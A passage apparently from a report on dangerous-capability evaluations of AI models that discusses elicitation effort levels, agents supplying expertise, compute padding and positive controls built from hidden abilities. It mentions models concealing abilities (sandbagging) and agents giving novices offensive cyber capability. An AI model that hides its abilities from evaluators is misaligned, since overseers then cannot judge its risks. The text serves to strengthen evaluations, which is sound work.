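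The level an evaluation needs depends on who might misuse the model. CSIS describes each actor as starting with some money, skill and equipment, and AI as supplying part of what the actor lacks. A null result at Level 2 might be enough if the danger comes mainly from amateurs. If a state might steal the weights, the evaluation needs Level 4, and perhaps more.

Reference procedures also become outdated. An agent that suited the models of 2025 may limit the performance of 2026 models, so the standard would have to specify how to adapt the agent to each model. The effort needed may also fall, so that one prompt soon achieves a result that requires a specialist team today. The AI Security Institute suggests that elicitation experiments could be an inexpensive way to forecast what later models will do. If so, a success at Level 3 is an early warning that later models may succeed at Level 1.

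### When agents supply the expertise

An obvious objection to the trial table is that AI agents now do much of the work that two or three of its rows measure. Sperisen and colleagues found that agents give people without special expertise access to offensive cyber capabilities. Constantin reports that on Zero Energy the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. A beginner who runs such an agent for a weekend would score 0 for labour and skill, even if the search were as good as a specialist's.

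One answer is to rate the skill of the whole process, whether it came from people or software. Positive controls could provide the evidence this rating would need. An agent that recovers as many hidden abilities as a specialist team would get the same points as the team. Without such a test, evaluators shouldn't assume that an agent good at hacking is also good at eliciting another model's abilities.

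Compressed time is harder to deal with. The rule for security boxes divides unattended hours by three, so a 15.4-hour run would count as about 5 hours of labour and score 0. That seems reasonable for one run but not for a thousand at once. The trial table counts unattended work only as compute, which avoids counting it twice. But 160 hours of labour in 2027, with better agents, may achieve far more than 160 hours did in 2025. Evaluators would have to report the date and the agents they used, and readers couldn't safely compare totals from different years. The reference levels are easier to compare over time, because evaluators can run an old procedure and a new one on the same controls.

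Agents can also build on each other's work. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use another model's progress, which saved it time and money. If evaluators scored only the second run, they would understate the effort required. They need to reset the test between runs or add the first model's time and money to the total.

### Spending without skill

Developers would have a reason to inflate an effort score, since a higher one makes a null result look stronger. Compute is the easiest factor to inflate. In the trial table, GPT-5.6 Sol's null result scores 11. Spending 64 times as much on identical runs, or about $129,000, would raise the score to 14, which is more than the sandbagging team scored after two rounds. Evaluators would learn a lot from the extra runs, but only about the one procedure they repeated.

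The smooth maximum makes this worse. The same spending would raise GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 4.1 to 7.0, because the rule gives the most weight to the largest factor. It suits a calculation of total cost, but a measure of how thoroughly someone searched needs to give credit for variety.

Evaluators could stop awarding points for compute once the success rate levels off, but this doesn't help when the rate stays at zero, which might mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the procedure would never reveal it. Requiring a minimum level on every factor would block the simplest form of padding, but a company could still hire specialists and give them little to do.

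Developers can inflate the score for access too. They may describe access as "employee-like" even though its terms restrict who the evaluators can talk to or which models they can write about. Points for access should therefore depend on what the evaluators did with it. A team that could have fine-tuned the model but never tried should score the same as a team that couldn't.

Positive controls are the best defence, because spending more won't recover a hidden ability if the method is wrong. But a developer who knows the controls can tune a procedure to them, so an outside body would have to build them, keep some secret and replace them regularly. Evaluators would then report both what they spent and how many of the secret controls they recovered, so that readers could see when a large budget had achieved very little.

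Padding does less harm to a rating of the effort required to elicit a capability than to a rating of the effort behind a null result. If a developer claims that eliciting a dangerous capability takes $100,000, anyone who does it for $500 disproves the claim. A null result can't be checked this way, because other people's failures don't show whether the first team searched well.
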